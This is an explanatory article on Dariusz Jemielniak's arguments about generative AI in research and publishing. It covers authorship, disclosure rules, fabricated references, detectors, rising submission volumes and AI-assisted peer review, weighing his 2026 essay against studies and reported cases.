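# Dariusz Jemielniak on generative AI in academic research and scholarly publishing

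## Jemielniak and his guide to using AI in research

Dariusz Jemielniak is a professor of management at Kozminski University in Warsaw and a vice-president of the Polish Academy of Sciences. He writes about generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of examples to produce text, images or code on request, and about its effects on academic work. He wrote *Using AI in Academic Writing and Research* (2025), a guide for academics, with Eldar Haber, Artur Kurasiński and Aleksandra Przegalińska. In December 2026 he published *Czart zwany chatem* ("A Devil Called Chat"), an essay on that year's scandals over AI-assisted writing. He argues in it that whether someone used AI is a separate question from whether the result is any good.

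Academics adopted generative AI quickly. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics*, a primer by scientists for scientists with little computing background, lists e-mails, literature searches, data analysis, code and the writing of papers among the technology's uses. It also cites a 2025 survey in which over 90% of German university students used generative AI, up from 63% in 2023. Some of these students will soon be researchers. The disputes that followed concern who counts as the author of a text that a model helped to write, and whether authors owe readers a disclosure of whether and how they used AI. Others concern fabricated content (invented references, data or facts presented as real) and the extra text that people have to read.

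### From Wikipedia to the Academy

Jemielniak's early research was on software engineers and other knowledge workers. He then studied Wikipedia's community by taking part in it, and described its social organisation in the ethnography *Common Knowledge?* (2014). On the Polish Wikipedia he had served as an administrator, a "bureaucrat" (a user who can grant administrator rights) and a "check-user" (one of the few people allowed to inspect technical records for signs that one person is running several accounts). From 2015 to 2025 he sat on the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia.

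In those years, he supported paid editing, where someone writes Wikipedia articles for a client, provided that it met certain conditions. He also wanted less bureaucracy in the projects and more academics taking part in them. Wikipedia editors ask whether a published source supports a sentence, and often don't know who wrote it. His relaxed attitude to AI-assisted writing may come from that habit, though this is a guess.

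His methods changed over time. *Thick Big Data* (2020) argues for combining data science, which can find a pattern across millions of posts, with online ethnography, which can find out what the people posting meant. In the same year he and Przegalińska published *Collaborative Society*, on how people work together through digital technology. More recently he has studied disinformation, including its role in the falling uptake of mandatory vaccinations in Poland. His book *Anti-Science* (2026) is part of his work on mistrust of science.

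Jemielniak became a vice-president of the Polish Academy of Sciences in 2022. The Academy is both a national society of scholars and the parent body of a large network of research institutes. Since 2024 he has also sat on the governing board of the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, an EU body. He was interested in university policy well before AI became part of it. He and the anthropologist Davydd Greenwood wrote an article on rescuing the public university, published online in 2013, and between 2010 and 2014 he argued over the reform of Polish higher education in the national press. His positions give his opinions on AI a wider hearing than most professors get, but he published the 2026 essay under his own name, not as a ruling by the Academy.

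### How a language model writes, and why it invents references

A large language model is the kind of generative AI that produces text. ChatGPT runs on one. To build such a model, developers gather an enormous amount of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the token that really came next would have been a little more probable. The trained model can take any opening and give a probability to every token that might follow.

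Writing is the same calculation run over and over. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and calculates again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(passage) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

No term in that product represents truth. True sentences often get a high probability because the training text contains many of them, which is why the method works as well as it does. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and ratings of its output, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. The European Geosciences Union (EGU), which has its own journals, tells authors that the resulting tools go well beyond spelling checkers and translation software and can help to structure and organise a paper.

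References show the weakness of the method. If a researcher asks for a study of trust among Wikipedia editors, the model can reproduce the form of a reference perfectly, with surnames, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers, because its training text contained millions of them. But a particular article may have appeared there only once or twice, which is often too few times for the model to reproduce its details. The model may then combine plausible parts into a reference to an article that does not exist, with the surname of someone who does write about Wikipedia, a title containing "trust" and "online communities", and a journal that publishes such work. Further training can make this worse if the raters prefer a full, confident answer to an admission of ignorance.

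Babl and Babl (2023), in *Generative artificial intelligence*, tested whether the free version of ChatGPT could write a decent conference abstract. They had a person without medical training give it a table of invented but correctly calculated data. The abstract followed the instructions, read well and contained no obvious errors, but one of its references was fictitious. Because the prose around the false reference was good, a reader had no reason to become suspicious. A single abstract from a 2023 model is not enough to estimate an error rate for the tools in use today.

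Many current AI systems search the web or a database before answering and give the results to the model. This makes invented references rarer, because the model can copy a real record, but it can still cite a real article that does not support the claim. Times Higher Education has published advice for academics that covers both errors. It recommends opening every source, checking the title, authors, year and DOI (the article's permanent identifier), and reading the abstract to confirm that it supports the claim. It also suggests asking the AI for search terms and doing the search oneself. Checking a claim that rests on a detail of method or a single number requires reading the paper itself.

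### From manuscript to publication

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript or grant proposal by other researchers before a journal or funder accepts it. Procedures differ between fields, but the author usually submits the manuscript to one journal, with declarations about funding, conflicts of interest and, at many journals now, the use of AI. An editor reads it and may turn it down at once, which academics call a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor looks for reviewers, commonly two or three people who work on related questions. Journals seldom pay reviewers, and many of the people asked decline.

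Reviewers usually stay anonymous to the author, and in double-anonymous review the journal also hides the author's name from them. Each reviewer writes a report and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. Most accepted papers have gone back to the author at least once, sometimes for months of extra work. After acceptance, the publisher edits the text, typesets it and puts it online. If someone finds a serious fault later, the journal can print a correction or retract the paper. A retraction formally withdraws the journal's backing but leaves a record that the paper existed. Many authors also post a preprint, a public version that reviewers have not yet approved, so the text may circulate long before this process ends.

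Reviewers judge whether the method suits the question and whether the conclusions follow from the results. They do not normally repeat the research, so they rely heavily on the author's honesty for the rest. A false reference may look odd to a reviewer who specialises in the subject, or the publisher's software may fail to match it to a DOI, but the standard procedure makes only the author responsible for opening every source on the list. Peer review also has problems that predate language models. Reviewers often disagree about the same manuscript, and a small minority of scholars does much of the reviewing, a load that AI may now be increasing.

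Grant proposals go through a similar process, except that the work has not been done yet. Reviewers may have some pilot data and the applicant's record, but they have no main results to check, so they judge the plan largely through the prose that presents it. They also usually rank it against other plans for a fixed sum of money. Help with the prose could therefore matter more in a proposal than in a paper.

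### The 2025 guide

The guide's four authors work in different fields. Haber is a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, where he co-directs a centre for law and technology. Przegalińska is a philosopher and data scientist and a vice-rector of Kozminski University. Kurasiński is an entrepreneur and investor who comments on technology. Jemielniak and Przegalińska had already co-written *Strategizing AI in Business and Education* (2023), which covers how organisations adopt AI.

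Palgrave Macmillan released Haber and colleagues' 147-page e-book on 24 May 2025. It has eight chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. The first covers the history of artificial intelligence "from winter to renaissance", where "winter" is the field's term for periods when funding and interest fell sharply. The next chapters cover generative AI for research, writing and publishing, data management and analysis, and presentations. The last three cover future trends and emerging tools, practical tips and resources, and regulation and ethics in academia.

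According to the publisher's description, the book also covers grant proposals and teaching, including ways to personalise what students learn, and is meant for readers who want to lead their institutions through the change. Grants and teaching don't appear in any chapter title. Peer review appears in neither the description nor the chapter titles, although the chapter on publishing very likely touches on it.

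The publisher markets the book to academics "eager to integrate AI into their work", so it is a guide for people who have already decided to use the software and want to do it properly, rather than for readers who doubt whether researchers should use it at all. The blurb is unusually enthusiastic (AI tools can "revolutionize" academic writing, and the book is an "indispensable roadmap"), but it was written to sell the book, so we can't judge from it how cautious the four authors are.

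Palgrave's public description and chapter list give the book's topics but not its advice. They don't show which tasks the authors would hand to a model and which they would keep for the researcher, or what checks they ask for before a generated reference or analysis goes into a paper. The only signs of their views on authorship and disclosure are the word "ethical" in the subtitle and the heading of the last chapter. These don't show whether the authors think, for example, that a researcher who has a model polish one paragraph should declare it. Their views on institutional policy are equally unclear. It would be wrong to fill these gaps from the title or from Jemielniak's later essay, since he wrote the essay alone and three other people share responsibility for the book.

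The publisher's description says that the book uses real-life examples yet keeps its "level of generalization high enough" to stay relevant for a few years. These aims conflict, because instructions for a particular product may be wrong within months, and a rule general enough to outlast any product, such as "open every source you cite", doesn't need a book to explain it. More than eighteen months after publication, the chapter on emerging tools is the most likely to be out of date. The chapter on regulation may be too, because journals and universities have kept rewriting their rules.

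There is also a disagreement over substance. The publisher presents AI as a way to enhance a scholar's research capabilities. According to the advice in Times Higher Education, AI can open new avenues for research but may also nudge scholars towards narrower topics with plenty of data and away from areas with little. A single researcher could work faster while the field as a whole studied fewer topics. Checking each reference would not prevent this, since every paper might be sound. The chapter titles do not show whether the four authors address this problem.

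A reviewer of a competing handbook recommended the book as further reading in March 2026. This suggests that people in the field know of the book, but it is little evidence of whether its advice works.

Jemielniak's own views are easier to establish from the essay, which he wrote alone. The weekly *Polityka* printed it on 1 December 2026, and its popular-science site Pulsar published it the next day. In it, he names the cases he has in mind, including a Nobel laureate in literature and a government-funded report on Poland's national brand.

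## Whether it matters that AI helped write a text

Jemielniak writes that people arguing over the scandals of 2026 confused the question of whether the author used AI with the separate question of whether the result is any good. He treats the author's honesty as a third question, which depends on whether the author kept to the agreed rules and told the truth in any declaration about AI. Someone can, for example, write a good text with a model and lie about having used it.

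In *No One Has Run the AI Studies*, Saunders (2026) compares two opinion pieces from August 2026 that show why the distinction is useful. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, used AI to shorten an essay against tariffs for the *Financial Times*. The newspaper forbids AI in the writing process, though Hausmann said he hadn't known this. It added a note to the essay and began a review. Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at Berkeley, used AI to edit an article for the *San Francisco Standard*. The *Standard* allows this as long as people stand behind every article, so she had broken no rule. The student newspaper ran her text through an AI detector (software that estimates whether a model wrote a text) and printed the score anyway. She spent the week defending herself, and according to Saunders, nobody discussed her argument about university admissions.

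The questions of whether an author used AI and whether the text is good do overlap, though. Checking a declaration about AI use requires finding out whether the author used it. AI use is also weak evidence about quality, since a reader who knows that a model drafted the reference list has a good reason to check the references. But Jemielniak's argument requires only that knowing AI was used doesn't settle whether a text is good, and he is surely right about that.

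### The report on Poland's self-image

"Polaków portret własny" ("Poles' Self-Portrait") came out of a government-funded project on the national brand. Barbara Mróz-Gorgoń, a marketing professor who had been the government's plenipotentiary for promoting that brand, co-wrote it. Jemielniak thinks she was plainly negligent. The text places Katowice, a city in southern Poland, in the north, and presents "chlebowość" (roughly "breadness") as a deep thought, without quotation marks or context. He writes that a first reading would have caught both, and questions whether anyone read the text.

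The public was angry instead that ChatGPT had "written" the report and that the state had paid 200,000 złoty for it. Jemielniak answers with the ministry's account, which the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* had described. According to that account, the whole project cost about 222,000 złoty and included another report, workshops and focus groups, and the criticized report had no budget line of its own. He uses the case to show that people can focus so much on how a text was produced that they barely look at its faults, which would be just as bad if a person had made them.

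The critics' view has some merit here. Someone who writes a sentence about Katowice has to think about where it is, but can accept a generated paragraph without doing so. If a model produced the passage, that would help explain how such an error got into print and suggest where to look for others.

### Tokarczuk and Falade

According to Jemielniak, the Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk drew criticism for discussing plots and ideas with an AI model. He thinks she should use AI as much as she likes, provided she stays in charge, a condition he takes from the "Human+AI" approach of the entrepreneur Aureliusz Górski. He argues that great writing consists of departing skilfully from the standard, while developers train language models on what is typical, so Tokarczuk's books will remain her own. He says that he will stop buying her books if she starts writing what he could get from his own AI subscription,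 and that the market will settle the matter faster than online critics.

The condition that a writer be at the helm fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because it concerns how a text came about, which he has just told readers to separate from its worth. He could reply that a writer's control makes the book good, but then the condition adds nothing to the demand for a good book. More likely he cares about authorship for its own sake, at least in literature, and so do his opponents.

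His third case is Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas. Fourteen publishers bid for Falade's first crime novel, and Minotaur Books won with an offer of more than two million dollars. Jemielniak writes that an editor then began to have doubts after reading objections from a popular anonymous account on X. Falade denies the accusation and nobody has publicly shown any evidence, but the deal collapsed. Jemielniak regards this as punishment on mere suspicion.

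Other reports support the outline but complicate the conclusion. According to Duke (2026), in *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*, an editor accused Falade of using AI to write parts of the book. Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, withdrew the manuscript on 29 July, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a long blog post, reports that he did so because the agency could no longer substantiate what Falade had told it about AI use while it was submitting the book to publishers. The agency also indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade points to time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages.

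If the blog is right about this, the agency acted on doubts about Falade's honesty as well as on suspicion of AI use, and Jemielniak counts honesty as a legitimate concern. This doesn't mean Falade lied. People's accounts of how they wrote something can change for innocent reasons, and no one held a hearing where he could explain. But the case is less clear than it looks in the essay.

A publisher also has a financial reason to ask whether AI helped write a text. SmarterArticles notes that US copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship. A company that pays two million dollars for a novel is buying the exclusive right to sell it, and it may not get that right for passages a model wrote, however good they are.

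### Moral panic, or fear for status

Jemielniak calls the reaction to AI-assisted writing a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described this pattern in the early 1970s, using the British alarm over two youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers. In a moral panic, a community unites against a "folk devil" and reacts out of proportion to any demonstrated harm. The alarm eventually fades, and people find a new target for their outrage. Jemielniak says the folk devil is now anyone accused of writing with an AI model.

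Calling a reaction disproportionate requires some idea of the harm. Nobody has established any harm in Falade's case, so the description fits. It fits less well where someone has looked into the facts. *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026) recounts that Thélyson Orélien's debut novel was a bestseller in Quebec and was collecting award nominations when accusations of AI use began. His publisher dropped him in October after finding what it says is evidence that he used AI to write the book. Readers may still think the penalty too harsh, but the publisher did not act on a rumour alone.

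Unlike literary agents, universities and research bodies have procedures for handling misconduct complaints, and these do not always go against the accused. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI. The complaint alleged that her book *The AI Paradox* contained invented references and other signs of AI use. The dismissal does not establish how she wrote the book, but it suggests that the research community is not panicking about AI use.

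The essay's introduction mentions two more academics who got into trouble, a senior official at an American university and a statistician from Chicago. The descriptions fit Santiago Schnell and Nicholas Polson, though they may fit others too. Schnell, who had warned against cheating with AI, resigned as provost of Dartmouth after a faculty investigation found undisclosed AI assistance in some of his academic writing and in an opinion article, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* (2026). The finding concerned disclosure, so by Jemielniak's distinction it was fair to investigate, whatever the quality of the texts.

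By 26 August 2026, an account in Polson's name had posted 258 working papers that year on SSRN, a preprint site, including 104 in August. 李 and 安 (2026) report in *1个月写104篇论文，这位终身教授的产出速度吓到同行* that many ran to dozens of pages. Vadim Sokolov, a co-author on more than a hundred, said that the work had often started from existing notes, derivations, code or drafts, and that some papers might contain errors but none were fake. He admitted that the authors had not disclosed AI use consistently and should have disclosed it where it was heavy. The papers were removed from SSRN after people started asking questions.

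Michał Wróblewski, a sociologist, also thinks that academics overreacted to the Polish report, but he gives a different reason. In *Sztuczna inteligencja i lęki akademii* (2026), he suggests that they may fear a future in which individual authorship is obsolete and knowledge no longer brings social status. The English version of his article, Krytyka Polityczna's *Artificial intelligence and the fears of academia* (2026), reports that the spokesperson for the conference of Polish rectors demanded an apology from Mróz-Gorgoń for saying that "every second professor in the world uses" AI, and that some academics called the affair a disgrace to Polish science. Wróblewski, who uses language models for literature reviews and translation, considers much of the criticism justified and is surprised only by its intensity.

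If the reaction is a moral panic, it will fade by itself, but if it is a fear of losing status, it should go on as long as the models keep improving. Jemielniak comes close to Wróblewski's view later in the essay, where he writes that ingenuity and intellect used to be scarce goods and compares them with diamonds. Once synthetic diamonds had become chemically indistinguishable from natural ones, their wholesale price fell by about 90% from 2018, according to a De Beers figure he cites. But neither explanation refutes the critics, because a professor who is anxious about her standing may still be right that the report was bad and that its authors should have said how they produced it.

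### What an "AI" label does to readers

Jemielniak cites a 2024 poetry study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery to show that the label alone changes how people judge a text. The study consisted of two experiments with readers who had no special training in literature. In one, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT had produced in that poet's style, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they tended to mistake ChatGPT's poems for human ones.

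In the other experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that a person had written the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing. The group told nothing preferred the AI poems. Readers told that AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities than readers told that a person had, regardless of who had actually written them.

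This is good evidence that a label can lower a rating without any change in the text. It is also a problem for Jemielniak's argument about Tokarczuk. If ordinary readers prefer the typical, easily understood poem when they don't know where it came from, the market may not reward skilful departures from the standard as he expects. The study used an early ChatGPT and short poems, so it is weak evidence about novels.

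We can learn even less from it about science. Nobody can show that a reader is mistaken about how much she likes a poem, but a reader of a paper wants to know whether its claims are true. Because models invent references, a label saying that AI helped write the paper might reasonably make her check it more carefully. Lower trust could then be a sensible response to risk rather than prejudice. To find out, someone would have to give researchers the same sound and unsound papers with different labels, and see whether the AI label helped them find errors or only made them harsher towards every paper.

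Jemielniak hypothesizes that the label provokes people because text now has an "uncanny valley". The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori used that term in 1970 for his proposal that people like robots more as they come to resemble humans, until the likeness is almost perfect and sympathy turns into revulsion. Jemielniak points out that "AI slop" is a phrase of disgust, and that people use it for prose that is fluent, obliging, tidy and slightly off the point. Merely bad writing has always existed, and people react to it with indifference. His hypothesis would explain why people who can't reliably identify machine text still dislike it so much when they think they have found some.

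### Why authorship might matter anyway

An author's name on a paper shows who is responsible for it. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, ruled out AI tools as authors because a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or enter into a copyright agreement. This argument only concerns who can be named as an author. A person may still use a model and take responsibility for the result, so Jemielniak and the journals could easily agree on this point.

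Credit is harder to fit into his scheme. Commenting on Polson's output, the economist Michael Makowsky argued that new ideas are easy to come by in research and that the hard part is working them out. According to 李 and 安's summary, he suggested that a researcher could use AI to expand half-formed ideas into papers and so publicly claim them early. He called this speculation and did not say that Polson had done it. If someone did, whoever later did the hard part would find the idea already claimed, which would be unfair however good the early papers were.

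People can disagree about who deserves credit for a proof even when nobody doubts that it is correct. Krytyka Polityczna describes a complaint that began to circulate after OpenAI announced that its model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Mathematicians who had been close to a solution, and who had used GPT models in their own work, worried that the breakthrough had drawn on their efforts.

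The strongest argument that AI help matters is that some texts are used to judge the writer's competence. Stankova's article called for the return of the SAT, a standardised entrance test, at the University of California. According to Saunders, one of her reasons was that applicants now get AI to write their application essays. An admissions officer reads an essay to learn what the applicant can do, and she can't learn that from one written by a model, however good it is. The same is true of a doctoral thesis, and partly true of a grant proposal, since the funder is also choosing a person to do the work. Jemielniak's distinction leads to the wrong conclusion in such cases, because the reader mainly wants to know who wrote the text. Stankova's own use of AI does not undermine her point, because her article was not a test of her ability.

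### What journals require

Journals wrote their first rules quickly, after a few papers had listed ChatGPT as a co-author. In January 2023 *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author and that researchers must document any use of one. *Science* went further the same week and banned text generated by such tools. It lifted the ban in November 2023 and now lets authors use the tools if they disclose how. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, barred AI authors and required disclosure in May 2023.

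Both have remained the standard at the large publishers, which also hold the human authors responsible for everything in the paper, including any errors a model introduced. The publishers differ on how much AI help an author can use before having to disclose it. The medical editors ask for a statement in the cover letter and another in the paper, which goes in the acknowledgements for help with writing and in the methods section for help with data, analysis or figures. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, exempts "AI assisted copy editing", meaning changes to the grammar, style or tone of human-written text. An author who has a model polish one paragraph may therefore have to declare it to a medical journal but not to *Nature*.

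These rules cover responsibility and honesty, and none of them treats AI-assisted prose as worse. They leave quality to the reviewers, which is close to the separation Jemielniak asks for.

### Data, code and replication

Jemielniak argues that scientists don't need to guess a text's worth from the effort behind it, because they can check the data, code and reviews and repeat the result. In his view, anyone who asks instead how many hours the author spent writing gives up science's best tools.

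This is quite right for some work. A statistical analysis gives the same answer no matter who typed the code, and if the data are public, another researcher can run it in an afternoon. But most critics care less about how long someone spent writing the text than about who checked it and who is responsible for it, which the data don't always show.

The checks also happen less often than Jemielniak's argument requires. Reviewers seldom rerun an analysis, and replication comes years after publication, if at all. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. People had written all of those papers without language models, which supports Jemielniak's argument by showing that human authorship guaranteed very little. However, the papers had also passed peer review,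 which does not help his case for relying on such checks.

Much academic work has no data or code to share. A philosopher's paper consists of its argument, which a good reader can judge from the page. A historian's paper depends on documents that perhaps few other people have read. An ethnographer's depends on field notes that nobody else may see, often because the researcher promised confidentiality to the people in them. Jemielniak's *Common Knowledge?* is an ethnography, and its readers trust that he spent the time among Wikipedia's editors and that they told him what he reports. Because a model could write a convincing paragraph about an interview that never took place, knowing that a person wrote such a book from experience is part of the evidence.

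So his reply works best for quantitative research with open materials, and gets weaker as more depends on the author's word. Polson's papers fall in between. Some contain complex derivations and empirical analyses that a specialist could check, but hardly anyone could check 258 papers.

### The penalty for honesty

Jemielniak wants authors to declare their use of AI truthfully, but he also believes the label makes readers mark a text down unfairly. If both are right, authors are penalised for being honest. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann measured a similar effect in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In thirteen experiments, participants had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. The people being judged included professors, analysts and managers. The effect changed little with the wording of the disclosure or with whether it was voluntary or compulsory. It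 was weaker among participants with a favourable attitude to technology.

These experiments measured how much people trust a person, not how they judge a manuscript, so they don't show that a reviewer would reject a paper because of its AI statement. They do suggest that a journal can't remove the penalty just by making everyone disclose.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. An author who cares only about reputation would weigh one loss against the other. Call the loss from disclosing D, the loss from exposure E and the chance of exposure p. Hiding the use is then the cheaper choice when

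p × E < D

If authors lose twice as much trust when they are caught hiding AI use as when they disclose it, hiding it preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one half. For light editing, that chance is probably far lower. Most authors are not this calculating, and many would disclose because it is right, but under these conditions the disclosure rule burdens only scrupulous authors.

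The loss of trust from disclosing AI use also falls unevenly across countries. Wróblewski points out that AI translation helps scholars outside the English-speaking world, who have to compete in a language that is not their own. A Polish sociologist who declares that a model translated her article accepts a loss of trust that a native speaker in Chicago doesn't face, though the declaration doesn't show whether her research is sound. An exemption for copy-editing spares authors who write in imperfect English, but it doesn't clearly cover those who write in Polish and have a model translate their work.

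## What cheap text costs editors and reviewers, and which rules could help

A reader may be able to judge a text without knowing who wrote it, but judging takes time. Jemielniak thinks this is why AI-generated text irritates people even when it is fairly decent. A model produces a paragraph for a fraction of a grosz (a hundredth of a złoty), but reading it takes as long as it always did. Until recently, writing took more effort than reading, so authors had a reason to filter their own work before sending it out. Now editors, reviewers and ordinary readers have to spend their own time doing the filtering.

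A hypothetical journal receives 1,000 submissions a year, of which 100 are worth publishing. Its editors spend 20 minutes screening each submission, which takes about 333 hours in total, or 3.3 hours per good paper. Writing then becomes easier, and another 1,000 submissions arrive, only 10 of them good. The editors now need about 667 hours to find 110 good papers, or 6.1 hours each. The added screening takes about 33 hours for each of the ten extra good papers.

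hours per good paper = hours per submission ÷ share of submissions that are good

The result depends on the extra submissions being worse. If 100 of the second thousand were good, the time per good paper would stay at 3.3 hours, though the journal would still need twice as many hours in total. The result also depends on bad papers taking as long to screen as good ones. If the editors could deal with each extra submission in five minutes, the time per good paper would rise only to 3.8 hours. Clumsy prose used to help editors screen out bad papers quickly, but a language model can fix the prose without improving the research.

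Jemielniak's argument also assumes that writing was a large part of the work of producing a paper. That is untrue of a clinical trial, where recruiting patients and collecting data take far more work than writing. Generative AI should add the most papers where authors need no new data, as in literature reviews, commentary and mathematics.

### More papers, and more of them written with AI

Submissions to arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, fit this prediction. According to Nauka w Polsce's *Sztuczna inteligencja zalewa pracami naukowymi* (2026), the site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024, 26,646 a year later and 40,363 in September 2026. Annual growth rose from 30% to 51%. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says that the moderators have too much work and that papers can sit in the queue for weeks. He can no longer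 get through the daily list himself and uses AI to suggest which papers to read. AI may therefore reduce the work of reading too, which weakens Jemielniak's contrast, although Buzzard has to trust the AI's choice.

The counts don't show how many of the extra papers came from AI or how many were bad. The site has noticed more narrow, "low-value" papers, but some of the papers that annoy mathematicians are correct. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the University of Arkansas described one paper as basically slapdash, though it correctly solved a long-standing problem. Buzzard complains that such papers explain things badly, and says mathematics is about human understanding as well as correctness. Even a correct proof takes up a lot of readers' time if nobody can follow it.

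Few authors declare AI use, so researchers estimate it from vocabulary. Suppose models use a certain word k times as often as people do, and a share s of all abstracts has gone through a model. Then, roughly,

observed frequency ÷ expected frequency = (1 − s) + s × k

If k is 3 and the word turns up 1.4 times as often as its earlier trend predicts, s is 0.2, or 20%. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) applies this method to 2,741 words and several models at once. To measure the models' word preferences, the researchers had the models rewrite 2,000 abstracts that predate ChatGPT. They found that the influence of models on arXiv abstracts is still growing. Newer models have dropped "delve", once a typical ChatGPT word, so searching for the old giveaways will miss a lot of model-written text.

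Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) also analyzed vocabulary, and concluded that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had been processed with a language model. The share is probably higher now. But vocabulary doesn't show whether a model wrote a paper or only polished it, so none of these figures are estimates of "AI slop".

Guichard, Helme-Guizon and colleagues, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Academic Research*, cite a study in *Science* as showing that language models raise researchers' productivity by more than 89% but lower the quality of their work. In that study, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that the number of papers rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. The largest increases were among researchers at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language.

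Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of AI use, but a worse chance in papers with them. This supports Jemielniak well, because it suggests that polished writing no longer shows that the author put effort into the work. The finding doesn't show that AI made any particular paper worse, since researchers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't.

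### Fabricated references in published papers

An invented reference takes a second to read but several minutes to check. Hindi (2026), in *Teplitskiy*, reports that more and more papers contain them. Yusuke Sakai and colleagues (2026) looked for them in papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and most of those papers were from 2025. They were a small fraction of the conferences' papers, but all of them had passed peer review.

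Some papers may have been published without anyone reading them first. Chalhoub (2025), in *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*, cites a 2024 article in an Elsevier journal whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic." The authors, reviewers and editor all either missed this sentence or didn't check the text.

The errors are also getting harder to catch. *Фантомні посилання та криза рецензування* (2026) ("Phantom references and the crisis of peer review") starts from a manuscript with an entirely fabricated bibliography, then warns that newer systems, which search real databases, can produce perfectly formatted but empty texts that cite real sources. Software that looks up each reference would find nothing wrong.

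### Whether AI-assisted prose repels readers

Jemielniak attributes the irritation only partly to the burden on editors and reviewers. He also hypothesizes an "uncanny valley" in text, where nearly good machine prose repels readers, and says people have grown sensitive to the mannerisms of machine writing.

In a small test reported in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, improve passages from 2022 papers on language technology. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of original and improved passages without being told which was which. They preferred the AI versions by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement, on a scale where 2 is the strongest possible preference. There was no clear difference for trustworthiness. But the five researchers who gave interviews afterwards were mostly negative about AI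 writing.

This counts against the simple hypothesis, because the improved passages should have been in the valley, yet readers liked them. It fits better with the poetry experiments, in which the label made readers like the poems less. But a single passage can't show whether readers tire of the same mannerisms by the hundredth paper, which is closer to an editor's experience. In a proper test, readers would rate unlabelled texts ranging from obviously mechanical to indistinguishable from human writing, to show whether ratings dip just before the texts become indistinguishable.

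The study is also modest evidence that AI help improves papers, or at least their prose. Clearer prose could save editors time, but probably not enough. If it cut screening in the invented example from 20 minutes to 18, editors would still spend 5.5 hours finding each good paper.

Second-language authors may gain less from the improvement than they hope. Remisiewicz's review of AI in peer review, *Sztuczna inteligencja a recenzje naukowe* (2026), describes a 2025 study by Lepp and Smith on computer science publishing. Once AI had removed the grammatical errors, reviewers went from complaining about poor English to complaining that papers sounded like AI. They looked for phrases typical of language models and associated them with authors from countries where English isn't the main language.

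### How good AI detectors are

Jemielniak writes that the first AI detectors wrongly flagged large numbers of essays by second-language writers, and that newer ones do much better. He is right about the early ones. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written.

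The evidence on newer detectors also mostly supports him. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) tested three commercial products and found that the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for machine text, or the reverse, on longer passages. But they tested genres such as news and product reviews, not manuscripts by scientists writing in a second language. Guichard and colleagues go too far when they say that software cannot distinguish machine text from human text. Less specialised tools are still poor, however. Geng and colleagues trained open-source classifiers to tell several models and human authors apart, and these mistook about 20% or more of real abstracts for machine text.

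Even a good detector will wrongly flag some papers written without AI. If 800 of a journal's 1,000 submissions are free of AI, a false-alarm rate of 1% means eight wrongly flagged papers, and a rate of 20% means 160. Text that a person wrote and a model polished is even harder to classify, and many journals allow it. Jemielniak says that one can identify only a "lazy machine", and that an arms race continues between detectors, models and tools that make machine text seem human. An editor could reasonably use a detector to decide which papers to read closely, but shouldn't reject a paper because of its score alone.

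### AI as a reviewer

If reading is the bottleneck, editors and reviewers will be tempted to give it to a model too. Remisiewicz writes that more than three million articles appear each year and that, in some analyses, over 60% of review invitations don't produce a review. He cites a 2024 estimate that up to 17% of recent reviews at leading AI conferences contained substantial model-written text. In November 2025, Pangram's makers classed about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, one of these conferences, as fully AI-generated.

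AI-generated reviews can look better than they are. Remisiewicz describes an experiment by Marrella and colleagues (2025), who had ChatGPT review 11 published articles on hand surgery. On a standard scale of review quality, its reports scored about 4.8 out of 5, while human reviews scored 2.8 to 3.2. But 95–98% of its assessments favoured acceptance, so it would filter out few papers, and it agreed with the most prestigious journals' decisions in only about 30% of cases. Eleven papers is a tiny sample, and current models may be stricter.

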